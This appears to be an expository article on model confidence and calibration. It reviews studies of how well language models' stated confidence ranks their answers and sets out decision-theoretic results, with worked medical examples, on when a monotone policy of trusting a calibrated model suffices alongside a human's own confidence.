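Recalibration doesn't change ranking error if it keeps the confidences in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two categories. It improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reordered the cases and narrowed the gap the most. A small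 test on Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The gap also grew when the inputs were unlike the training data, both as the researchers corrupted images more severely and on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training set. Confidence is therefore a poorer guide to which answers to keep when the inputs are unfamiliar, which is when a user might most want a guide.

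### Confidence that language models put into words

Researchers with access to a language model's internal probabilities can use those as its confidence. Everyone else has to prompt the model for a number, usually from 0 to 100. This stated confidence refers to the model's own answer, so it corresponds to confidence in a label rather than to b.

In the strongest recent models, the number contains real information. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. It then tried to prove or disprove them. After the researchers set aside conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained:

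| Stated probability of success | Conjectures | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities averaged 0.617, and it solved 10.3% of the conjectures. The probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it solved than for those it didn't (AUROC 0.714). A mathematician with limited time should therefore start with the conjectures given the highest probabilities. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 conjectures at 0.75 or above, against 7.1% of the rest. However, this trend is based on only nine solutions, and some of the problems shared a proof strategy.

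Models were also more accurate when they stated higher confidence in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), where they had to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time overall but 76.2% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 25%, which implies an accuracy of about 4% for its other answers. With the same cut-off, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 52.2% of the time above it and about 3% below it, and Gemini 4 Carbon was right 52.8% of the time above it and about 2% below it. Each comparison has only two confidence levels, so it could hide ranges where accuracy falls as confidence rises.

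Results are less consistent across a wider range of models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 stated confidence levels across the whole scale, and its accuracy rose clearly with its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated confidence either near 25%, the level of a guess, or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers, and its accuracy hardly varied with confidence. It was one of Google's newest models in the test, so accuracy doesn't necessarily track confidence better with each release.

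Even when each model's accuracy rises with its stated confidence, the same confidence can correspond to different accuracy in two models. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro had average stated confidences of 97.9 and 97.8, but were right 97.1% and 84.3% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight of its models overconfident on a test with images, by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 59.6 points for others. It proposes using confidence only to sort answers into groups, then checking a sample from each group to estimate its accuracy.

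### Where the order breaks down

The most common failure is saturation, where a model rates its confidence near the top of the scale for almost every answer. Even if accuracy rises with confidence, this is of little use when nearly all the answers have the same rating. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that over 98% of Gemma 4 31B's numerical confidence ratings on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, were 100. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reported AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 for small open models, and these depended on the 3–13% of answers with ratings below the ceiling.

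On the research-level proofs in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of only about 2%, but an automatic checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model could achieve an error that low by giving every proof the same very low confidence, so the result doesn't show that accuracy rose with confidence.

Kumaran's experiments suggest one reason why stated confidence often only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model had to choose between giving its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Across models and tests, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC for predicting the later choice was 0.16 higher on average. In the four models that answered without a reasoning step, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence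 that it shared with the internal answer probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). So stated confidence seems to measure partly how likely the model is to give an answer rather than reply "I don't know".

A model's internal activity often contains better information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence does. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. The errors in stated confidence were concentrated where it was high.

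A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale. Confidence figures collected with different prompts therefore shouldn't be combined into a single curve of accuracy against confidence.

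Training can improve how well a model's stated confidence ranks its answers by accuracy, but this improvement only partly carries over to unfamiliar tasks. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points.

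| Extra training | AUROC, math | AUROC, other | Calibration error, math | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.657 | 34 | 47 |
| Reward for right answers | 0.732 | 0.642 | 32 | 52 |
| Examples with corrected confidences | 0.799 | 0.612 | 14 | 25 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.824 | 0.694 | 14 | 31 |
| Corrected examples, then the combined reward | 0.863 | 0.713 | 9 | 18 |

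Training that rewarded only right answers barely changed how well stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones on mathematics, and made the ranking slightly worse on the other benchmarks. Training on examples with corrected confidences nearly halved the calibration error on those other benchmarks but worsened the ranking, lowering the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to saturation. Fewer than 5% of the untrained model's confidences were below 0.5, and reward training can adjust only the confidences that a model states. They prove that the push toward or away from a given confidence is proportional to how often the model states it. The examples with corrected confidences were meant to spread the values out before reward training. Without those examples, a model trained with the combined reward was 39.1% less accurate on a hard mathematics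 test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

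## What changes when there are more than two outcomes or decisions?

A clinic can usually order another test before deciding whether to treat, and the patient may have a mild case, a severe case or a different disease. With only two outcomes, ill or not ill, extra decisions change little, because the best decision still moves in a fixed order from not treating to testing to treating as illness becomes more likely. Having more outcomes matters more if they have no natural order. A model can then become more confident in a label while the best decision moves away from the one that suits that label, even if the model is perfectly calibrated and the user has no other evidence.

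### Two outcomes and several decisions

Suppose the screening office can wait, test or treat, with these utilities:

| Decision | Patient is healthy (Y = 0) | Patient is ill (Y = 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Test | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Treat | −4 | −1 | 3 |

If p is the probability of illness, waiting has an expected utility of −10p, testing −1 − 2p and treating −4 + 3p. Each is a straight line in p with slope u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), shown in the last column. The first two lines cross at p = 0.125 and the last two at p = 0.6. The office should therefore wait when p is below 0.125, test when it is between 0.125 and 0.6, and treat when it is above 0.6.

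The same order holds whatever the utilities are. To the right of the point where two lines cross, the one with the larger slope is higher, so if a rise in p changes the office's decision, the new decision has a larger slope. Some decisions may never be best. If the utility of testing were 2 lower for every patient, its line would lie below one of the others at every p, and the office would go straight from waiting to treating at p = 4/13, or about 0.31.

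The order by slope may differ from what people expect. If the test is a biopsy and the treatment is tablets with bad side effects, the best decision becomes more invasive and then less invasive as p rises.

Extra decisions make the policy more sensitive to dips in the calibration curve, because each adds a threshold that a dip can cross. In the earlier model with four levels of confidence, the shares of ill patients were 0.05, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.70. The best decisions are wait, test, test and treat, so the dip from 0.30 to 0.20 doesn't change the decision. But if a fourth option replaced the test as the best choice at p = 0.25, the office should use it at b = 0.4 and go back to the test at b = 0.6. When the decision is a quantity, such as a dose whose best value rises steadily with p, any dip makes the best policy non-monotone.

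### Ordered outcomes

Now suppose that a patient may be healthy, mildly ill or severely ill. A standard drug works on the mild form, and a second drug works only on the severe form. Compared with the standard drug, the second drug is worse by 1 for a healthy patient and by 5 for a mildly ill one, and better by 4 for a severely ill one. Here are three patients:

| Patient | Healthy | Mild | Severe | Expected gain from the second drug |
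|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Patient C is more likely than A to be ill, and just as likely to be severely ill. Yet A should get the second drug and C the standard one. A severity score could reasonably rank C above A, but the best policy would then not be monotone in the score.

Two properties together rule this out. One is single crossing, a property of the utilities. If a higher action is at least as good as a lower one in some state, it must be at least as good in every higher state, and if it is strictly better in that state, it must be strictly better in every higher state. The gains of −1, −5 and 4 satisfy this because they change sign only once, from negative to positive.

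The other is the monotone likelihood ratio, a property of the signal, here the score. Let f(x | s) be the frequency of score x among patients in state s. The property requires that, for any scores x′ > x and any states s′ > s,

f(x′ | s′) / f(x′ | s) ≥ f(x | s′) / f(x | s).

A higher score is always relatively more likely in a higher state. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a higher state against a lower one are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a higher score never lowers them. The odds of severe against mild illness are 4 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, so a score that ranks C above A lacks the property. With only two outcomes, there is one pair of states, so the property just means that P(Y = 1 | b) never falls as b rises.

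The proof that the two properties are sufficient is short. Going from a lower score to a higher one multiplies the probability of each state s by some factor r(s), and the monotone likelihood ratio means that r(s) never falls as s rises. Let s* be the lowest state in which the higher action is at least as good. From s* upward there are only gains, and each is multiplied by at least r(s*). Below s* there are only losses, and each is multiplied by at most r(s*). Therefore

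expected gain at the higher score ≥ r(s*) × expected gain at the lower score.

If the higher action was worth taking at the lower score, it is still worth taking at the higher one. From A to B the factors are 0.6, 1 and 1.5, so the gain at B must be at least 1.5 times the gain of 0.6 at A, which is 0.9. The actual gain is 1.6. From A to C the factors are 0.4, 4 and 1, and the factor of 4 multiplies the largest loss. With more than two actions, the argument applies to each pair.

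### What the theorems prove

The oldest of these results comes from statistics. Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, proved that monotone rules are "essentially complete" for both finitely and infinitely many actions: for every rule, some monotone rule does at least as well on average in every state. A user can therefore consider only monotone rules, even without knowing how common each state is. Besides the monotone likelihood ratio, they assumed that utility in each state rises up to a best action and then falls, and that the best action is higher in higher states.

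Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a result about beliefs instead of actions. He calls one signal more favorable than another if, for every prior, it makes the state at least as likely to lie above any given level, and strictly more likely for some level. Higher signals are always more favorable if and only if the strict form of the monotone likelihood ratio property holds.

Milgrom also gives an example in which a higher profit is worse news about a manager's effort. A venture's profit is the manager's effort, between 0 and 0.9, plus either 0 or 1 from luck. The profit can be 0.9 only if the manager's effort was 0.9, while it can be 1.0 only if the manager did nothing and was lucky.

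Two of his other results apply to how a model's output is displayed. The first is that if every pair of signals can be ranked by favorability, a single number can carry all their information and has the strict property, however complicated the signals are. Patients A and C can't be ranked this way, so no single severity score can order them correctly for every user. The second result is that a score with the strict property keeps it when someone groups the score into bands such as low, medium and high.

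Athey (2002), in *Monotone Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, showed that the best action rises with the signal if the utilities have single crossing and the signal has the monotone likelihood ratio property. Athey and Levin (2001), in *The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems*, use a weaker condition on the signal and a stronger one on the utilities. The gain from a higher action must never fall as the state rises. A higher signal then only has to make the state at least as likely to lie above any given level, as C does compared with A. The two drugs fail the stronger condition because the gain falls from −1 for healthy patients to −5 for mildly ill ones. If those two numbers were swapped, the expected gain would be −1.0 for A and 0.2 for C, so only C should get the second drug.

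Karlin and Rubin's condition on utilities and Athey's overlap, but neither includes the other. Quah and Strulovici, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, found a weaker condition that covers both. They illustrate it with a firm that must choose a plant's capacity before it knows demand. Suppose the firm sells each unit for 1 and pays 0.2 per unit of capacity. Demand is either 10, with a production cost of 0.1 per unit, or 11, with a production cost of 0.75 per unit. A capacity of 13 makes more profit than a capacity of 9 when demand is low (6.4 against 6.3) but less when demand is high (0.15 against 0.45), so single crossing fails. The best capacity still rises with demand, from 10 to 11.

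Quah and Strulovici's condition, the interval dominance order, requires comparing a higher action with a lower one only if, in the lower state, the higher action is at least as good as every action between them. In the example, 13 is worse than 10 when demand is low, so 13 doesn't have to be compared with 9. They prove that if this condition and the monotone likelihood ratio property both hold, the best action rises with the signal and monotone rules are essentially complete.

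Single crossing is still needed if some actions may be unavailable. If the firm could only build a plant of size 9 or 13, it should build the smaller one for the higher demand. Milgrom and Shannon proved in 1994 that the best action rises with the state for every set of available actions if and only if single crossing holds.

All these theorems put the states on a single scale. *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* (Quah and Strulovici, 2010) explains why the result can fail when a state has two dimensions, such as the severity of a disease and the fitness of the patient. Suppose an operation gains 3 for a fit patient, however severe the disease. For a frail patient, it loses 1 if the disease is mild and 7 if it is severe. A doctor who knows the patient's fitness should operate on the fit and not on the frail, whatever the severity. If she doesn't know it and half the patients are fit,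 operating gains an average of 1 when the disease is mild and loses an average of 2 when it is severe. A signal of greater severity should then stop her from operating, though it would not change her decision if she knew whether the patient was fit.

A sum of functions with single crossing need not have single crossing itself. Quah and Strulovici prove that every positively weighted sum of two such functions has single crossing if and only if the ratio of the loss to the gain never rises with the state wherever one function is negative (a loss) and the other is positive (a gain). Here the ratio rises from 1/3 to 7/3, so the condition fails.

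### Classes without an order

Many classifiers choose among classes that have no order at all, such as types of skin lesion. They usually display the most likely class and its probability. Consider a model with three classes, where a biopsy gains 9 if the lesion is a melanoma and loses 1 if it is harmless:

| Patient | Benign mole | Keratosis (harmless) | Melanoma | Expected gain from a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
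| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |

The software labels both lesions "benign mole", with a confidence of 0.6 for D and 0.5 for E (a tie broken in favor of the mole). The doctor should overrule the more confident label and accept the less confident one. This can happen even when the model is calibrated. Suppose it gives D's probabilities to 100 patients, of whom 60 have moles and 40 have melanomas, and E's to another 100, split evenly between moles and keratoses. All its probabilities are then exactly right. For a user with no other evidence, calibration was enough to make trust monotone within each label when there were two classes, but it isn't enough with three if the user sees only the top class.

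A model's confidence in its top class determines the total probability of the other classes, but not how that probability is divided among them. Suppose a doctor accepts a prediction of "benign mole" only if the probability of melanoma is at most 0.1. If the model is calibrated, she can be sure from the confidence alone that the prediction is safe to accept only when the confidence is at least 0.9, because the probability of melanoma then can't exceed 0.1. At lower confidence, she needs to know how often cases shown with that confidence turn out to be melanoma.

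Displaying the probability of melanoma solves her problem and returns her to the case of two outcomes, but this solution depends on her utilities. Suppose the model adds a slow-growing cancer for which a biopsy gains only 3. A patient with a 20% chance of that cancer and no chance of melanoma should go home, since a biopsy would gain 0.6 and lose 0.8. A patient with a 12% chance of melanoma and no chance of the other cancer should have the biopsy, since it would gain 1.08 and lose 0.88. So even ranking patients by their total probability of cancer would put these two in the wrong order.

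A doctor choosing between two decisions can always use a single number, the sum of the class probabilities, each weighted by the gain from the biopsy in that class. The best policy is monotone in this sum. But a doctor with different utilities needs different weights, and with three or more decisions, each pair of decisions has its own sum.

A limited form of monotone trust holds even without any order. Suppose that sending a patient home is the best decision now, and would also be best if the lesion were certainly a mole. If the probability of a mole rises and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, sending her home stays best. This is because the probabilities move in a straight line towards certainty of a mole, and expected utilities are linear in the probabilities, so a decision that is best at both ends of the line is best all along it. For example, the probabilities of a mole,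 keratosis and melanoma might move from 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04, which lowers the chance of melanoma from 5% to 4%. The step from E to D doesn't meet this condition, because it reduces the probability of keratosis to zero and adds 0.4 to that of melanoma.

### Adding the decision maker's own confidence

The theory that combines model confidence with human confidence has so far covered only two outcomes and two decisions. In 2023, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez wrote that it might be feasible to extend it to several categories, or to outcomes and decisions measured in real numbers. They said one of the main challenges would be choosing natural conditions on the utilities, and they expected sequences of decisions to be considerably harder. Their card game and the 2026 analysis of learning by Corvelo Benz and colleagues are also binary.

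The result extends directly to several decisions if there are still only two outcomes. Alignment, the central condition of the 2023 paper, requires that P(Y = 1 | h, b) never fall when one confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. The best decision depends only on this probability, so under the same change in confidence it never moves down the list when decisions are ordered by how fast their expected utility rises with the probability.

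For ordered outcomes, single crossing is a natural candidate for the missing condition on utilities. Alignment would have to apply to the whole distribution of outcomes, so that a rise in h or b never lowers the odds of a higher state against a lower one. Under both conditions, Athey's theorem gives a monotone best policy. This leaves open how much small violations would reduce expected utility, and what b should represent, as a single number, when the model has a probability for each of several outcomes. If the outcomes have no order, alignment has no direct meaning until someone sorts them into two groups, such as lesions that need a biopsy and lesions that don't.

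## Why is calibration not enough when the decision maker has her own view?

If a screening office sees only the model's calibrated confidence b, its best policy is to treat when b is above a threshold. But when a doctor also has her own confidence h, the best policy may not be monotone, even with only two outcomes and two decisions.

### The theorem

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved this as Theorem 3 of their 2023 paper. The theorem assumes that both confidences are good evidence when taken separately:

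- The model is perfectly calibrated.
- The human confidence is monotone, meaning that P(Y = 1 | h) never falls as h rises. On average, the patients the doctor is more hopeful about do at least as well as the others.

In infinitely many decision problems that meet both conditions and have utilities of the usual kind, every monotone policy π(h, b) has a strictly lower expected utility than the best policy.

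"The best policy" here means the best one available to someone whose only information is h and b. The theorem also covers policies that depend on other influences, such as a drug shortage, so it still applies if a doctor varies her decisions at random. It holds whether b comes from a classifier or from a colleague who gives a second opinion as a probability.

### An example with six pairs of confidences

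The proof starts from a small example in which each confidence, h and b, has three levels. Suppose there are 600 patients, 100 at each of six pairs (h, b) and none at the other three. The table gives the share at each pair who would benefit from treatment.

| | b = 0.433 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | All patients at this h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High h | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.567 |
| Middle h | 0.3 | 0.7 | none | 0.5 |
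| Low h | 0.3 | none | none | 0.3 |

The model is calibrated. Of the 300 patients at b = 0.433, 70 + 30 + 30 = 130 would benefit, or 43.3%. So would 100 of the 200 at b = 0.5 and 70 of the 100 at b = 0.7. The doctor's confidence is monotone because the shares in the last column rise from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.567.

Let the utility be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so c = 0.5. The best policy is to treat patients at the three pairs where the share is 0.7 and not at the other three. This policy gives the correct decision for 420 of the 600 patients, or 70%.

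No monotone policy can do this. If the doctor treats at middle h and b = 0.5, she must also treat at high h and b = 0.5, where only 30% would benefit. Under the best monotone policy, she makes that mistake, treats at four pairs and is right for 380 patients, or 63.3%. Refusing treatment to everyone at b = 0.5 would be worse, because she would then also have to refuse it at high h and b = 0.433, where 70% would benefit.

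The doctor could be right for 340 patients, or 56.7%, using either her own confidence alone or the AI's confidence b alone. A monotone policy that combines the two therefore gains 6.7 percentage points over either one alone, but misses another 6.7 that a non-monotone policy could gain.

The same table works for any threshold c between 0.3 and 0.7. For other values of c, one can replace 0.3 and 0.7 with a number below c and a number above it, then recalculate b.

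### What calibration leaves open

Calibration fixes the average of each column of the table, but not how the shares vary around it. In the top row, where the doctor is very hopeful about the patient, the share who would benefit goes from 0.7 to 0.3 and back to 0.7 as b rises. Within this row, the model's numbers are therefore both inaccurate and in the wrong order, since a patient with a report of 0.5 is less likely to benefit than one with a report of 0.433.

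The overall share still rises from 43.3% to 50% between the first two columns, because patients at middle h are much more likely to benefit in the second column and patients at low h, few of whom would benefit, appear only in the first. These changes outweigh the fall among patients at high h.

The doctor's confidence has the same fault. It is a good guide on average over all values of b, but among patients with b = 0.5, the ones she is more hopeful about do worse.

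### One reversed pair is enough

The rest of the table matters less than it seems. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show in their Lemma 3 that a single reversal across the decision threshold rules out every monotone policy. Suppose that two levels of human confidence, h < h′, both occur together with the same b, and that

P(Y = 1 | h, b) > c > P(Y = 1 | h′, b).

Take any monotone policy, and let q and q′ be the shares of patients it treats at (h, b) and (h′, b). Because the policy is monotone, q is at most q′. The proof changes these two shares and leaves every other decision alone:

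- If q is smaller than q′, swap them. The new policy treats more of the patients at h, for whom treatment is better on average, and fewer of those at h′, for whom it is worse.
- If q and q′ are equal and above zero, lower q′.
- If both are zero, raise q.

Each change increases expected utility, so every monotone policy is worse than some other policy. The same argument applies to two levels of b at the same h.

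It also leads to a lower limit on the loss. Write p and p′ for the two probabilities, and recall that a wrong decision at a pair with probability p costs (g0 + g1)·|p − c| per patient, where g0 and g1 are the gains from deciding correctly for the two outcomes. A monotone policy leaves a share 1 − q untreated at (h, b) and treats at least a share q at (h′, b). It therefore loses at least the smaller of

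P(h, b)·(g0 + g1)·(p − c) and P(h′, b)·(g0 + g1)·(c − p′).

In the example both numbers are 1/6 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.067, which is exactly the difference between 70% and 63.3%.

Reversals can also affect most of the model's confidence levels at once. The 2023 paper constructs a case for any number k ≥ 2 of human confidence levels and any larger number of model levels. In each case, the model is calibrated and the human confidence is monotone, but there is a reversal at k − 1 of the model's levels.

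### A better model may not help

The theorem holds even for the usual ideal in machine learning, a model whose b equals the true probability of Y = 1 given all the features it receives. Suppose the model in the example receives only the result of one test, which has three possible results, occurring in 300, 200 and 100 of the patients. The true probabilities given these results are then 0.433, 0.5 and 0.7, and no amount of training data could improve on them. The doctor's confidence differs among patients with the same result because she has noticed something else about them. Only a model that received her observations, or h itself, could distinguish these patients.

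Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove this case with a different construction, in which the model's feature varies continuously. A simplified version has 100 patients at each of b = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, of whom 20, 50 and 80 would benefit. The doctor has low confidence in the patients at 0.2 and high confidence in those at 0.8. At 0.5, she has low confidence in 50 patients, of whom 35 would benefit, and high confidence in the other 50, of whom 15 would. Her confidence is still monotone overall, since 37% of the low group and 63% of the high group would benefit.

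In this version, the share of patients who would benefit rises with b at each level of h, so the doctor should never trust the model less because b is higher. But she should require a higher b for the patients she is more hopeful about, so the best policy is monotone in b but not in h. Theorem 3 can therefore apply even when trust in the model should not fall as its confidence rises. Trust should fall in the example with six pairs, where a doctor with high h should treat at b = 0.433 but not at b = 0.5.

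Letting software combine her view with the model's doesn't solve the problem either. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that when software merges a person's answer with a model's forecast, the result keeps the model's calibration but in general not the person's, because the software receives only her answer and not the probabilities behind it. The paper also studies systems that assign each case to either the person or the model. Such a system must be able to identify where each of them is better, and the paper shows that it can't do this when the person relies on information the system can't observe.

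### The No Free Lunch theorem

Theorem 3 is about whether the best policy is monotone, assuming that policy is known. But a doctor who has just started using a model doesn't know how h and b combine, and may want a rule that is safe in any clinic. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that almost no such rule exists.

The theorem applies to two or more parties whose stated probabilities are all calibrated, so here h must be a calibrated probability too. A rule turns these probabilities into a prediction of 0 or 1, without randomizing, and the aim is to be right as often as possible. A rule is called reliable if, in every possible population, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party acting alone. This is a low standard, but by the theorem, every reliable rule must essentially always follow the same party. When that party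 states exactly 0.5, the rule may choose either answer, as long as it always chooses the same one. The only other exception is when some party states exactly 0 or 1.

The theorem rules out several natural methods, including averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following whoever is more confident. To see how the proof works, take the rule that treats if the average of h and b is at least 0.5. When h = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the average is 0.4, so the rule overrules the doctor, who would have treated. The proof builds a population in which overruling her is a mistake:

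| Patients | h | b | Would benefit | Doctor alone | Model alone | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | no | wrong | right | right |
| 12 | 0 | 0.2 | no | right | right | right |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. Of the 5 patients for whom the doctor's confidence h is 0.6, 3 would benefit, and of the 15 for whom the model's confidence b is 0.2, 3 would. The doctor alone is right for 15 of the 17 patients, while the model and the averaging rule are each right for 14.

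If we add a mirror-image population of 17 patients, with h and b swapped, the averaging rule mistakenly overrules the model there and does worse than it. In the combined population of 34, the model and the decision maker both remain calibrated. Each alone is right for 29 patients, but the averaging rule is right for only 28.

The general proof works the same way for any rule. If a rule doesn't always follow the doctor, it overrules her at some pair of probabilities, and Peng and colleagues show how to build a population in which the rule is then less accurate than she is and no more accurate than the model. If the rule doesn't always follow the model either, they can build a population in which it is less accurate than the model and no more accurate than the doctor. Mixing the two populations gives one in which the rule is less accurate than both the doctor and the model. Only a rule that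 always follows the doctor or always follows the model avoids this.

Certainty is an exception because no further evidence can change it. If a calibrated model states a probability of 1, all such patients would benefit, whatever the doctor thinks of them. A probability of 0.95 does not give the same guarantee. Among 100 patients at b = 0.95, the 5 who would not benefit may all have the same h, and a rule that follows the model at exactly that h would be wrong for all 5. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving either the person or the model the main responsibility and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. Even the guarantee at 1 is limited in practice, because a finite record of correct predictions can't establish that a model is never wrong when it states 1.

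### How the two theorems differ

In Theorem 3, the decision maker can use only monotone policies, but she knows everything about how h, b and Y are related. Peng and colleagues allow policies of any shape but require her to choose one before she knows anything about the population. Their standard is also much lower, since a policy fails only if it does worse than the least accurate party, while in Theorem 3 it fails if it does any worse than the best policy.

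In the examples, each problem occurs without the other. Among the 34 patients, the monotone policy of treating only when one confidence is 0.6 and the other is 0.2 is right every time. The averaging rule fails there only because whoever chose it didn't know the population. In the example with six pairs, suppose the doctor's three levels are the calibrated values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.567. Treating when the average of h and b is at least 0.5 is then the best monotone policy, with an accuracy of 63.3% against 56.7% for either party alone. But no monotone policy reaches 70%, however much the doctor knows.

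The No Free Lunch theorem is not an argument against monotone policies. A rule that always follows one party is monotone, and it remains monotone if it defers to the other party when that party is certain.

De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Their decision maker knows how informative each source is, but not how the sources are correlated, and wants the highest payoff she can guarantee. In their example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment gains 30 for Covid and loses 20 for flu. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Treating everyone with a cough has an expected payoff of (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20)/2 = 8.5. Fever points to flu, so the best rule using fever alone is to treat everyone without one,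 which has an expected payoff of (0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20)/2 = 6.5. Without knowing the correlation, no rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, relying on the best single source always gives the highest guaranteed payoff. With more actions, it is usually better to use several sources, each for the choices it informs best.

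These worst-case results apply most strongly to a decision maker who gets no feedback. Peng and colleagues discuss two conditions under which she could do better. The first is that she and the model err independently, as jurors do in Condorcet's jury theorem, which makes a majority vote more accurate than a single juror. The second is that she can learn from past cases how her confidence, the model's confidence and the outcome are related. Peng and colleagues consider learning more promising because no one can guarantee that a person and a model err independently. Their theorem also applies only to accuracy. If the aim is to state a probability with a small squared error, the average of the forecasts is never worse than the least accurate forecast.

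### How contrived are the examples?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call their tables "very stylized" but reply that one reversed pair is enough for the argument, which is right as far as the theorem goes. The example with six pairs also doesn't depend on exact numbers. No monotone policy is best even if each of the six shares moves by up to 0.03 in either direction, with b recalculated to stay calibrated.

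But the theorem shows only that such cases exist, and the loss from a "suboptimal" policy can be very small. Suppose that the two pairs in a reversal each make up 1% of patients, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The best monotone policy then loses 0.01 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.001 in accuracy, or one extra mistake per thousand patients. The loss is large only if the reversal is common and both probabilities are far from c. If the shares in the six-pair example were 0 and 1 instead of 0.3 and 0.7, the best monotone policy would be right for 83.3% of patients and the best policy overall would be right for all of them. That would require a doctor who is completely wrong about one group of patients but whose confidence is still a good guide overall. Which kinds of shared and private information could produce such a pattern is a separate question. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call monotone policies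 "rational", but whether a policy must be monotone to be rational is also a separate question.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's later card game comes closest to testing a perfectly calibrated AI. For one group of players, they biased the sample of 21 visible cards to create reversals. If the pile had a larger share of red cards than the AI's confidence b, the sample favored black cards, and if it had a smaller share, the sample favored red ones. Among piles with the same b, a player who saw more red cards was therefore more likely to have a pile with a smaller share of them. The largest reversal in the chance of a red card was 0.20, compared with 0.06 in a group that saw an unbiased sample. Still, the best monotone policy was barely less accurate than the best policy. This is probably because the two kinds of pile with the same b call for different guesses only if their shares of red cards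 lie on opposite sides of 0.5, which can happen only when b is fairly close to 0.5.

The Human-AI Interactions dataset from Vodrahalli and colleagues provides evidence on less artificial tasks. Participants judged the period of paintings, sarcasm in online comments, the city shown in a photo, and whether a person described in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The 2023 paper used 15,063 of their predictions, grouped into three levels of h and eight of b. The city task had one reversal. The other three tasks had more, and the largest reversal was 0.06 in the painting task and 0.30 in the census task.

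These figures are weak evidence for the mechanism in Theorem 3. The AI in the dataset was not well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.11 on the census task, which may explain some of the reversals. Each task also had only about 32 different questions, or about four for each level of b, so one odd question could produce a reversal. The paper concludes that thresholding a participant's final confidence must be suboptimal on the three tasks with more reversals. This conclusion is too strong for a single utility function, because by the logic of Lemma 3 a reversal matters only if it crosses c.

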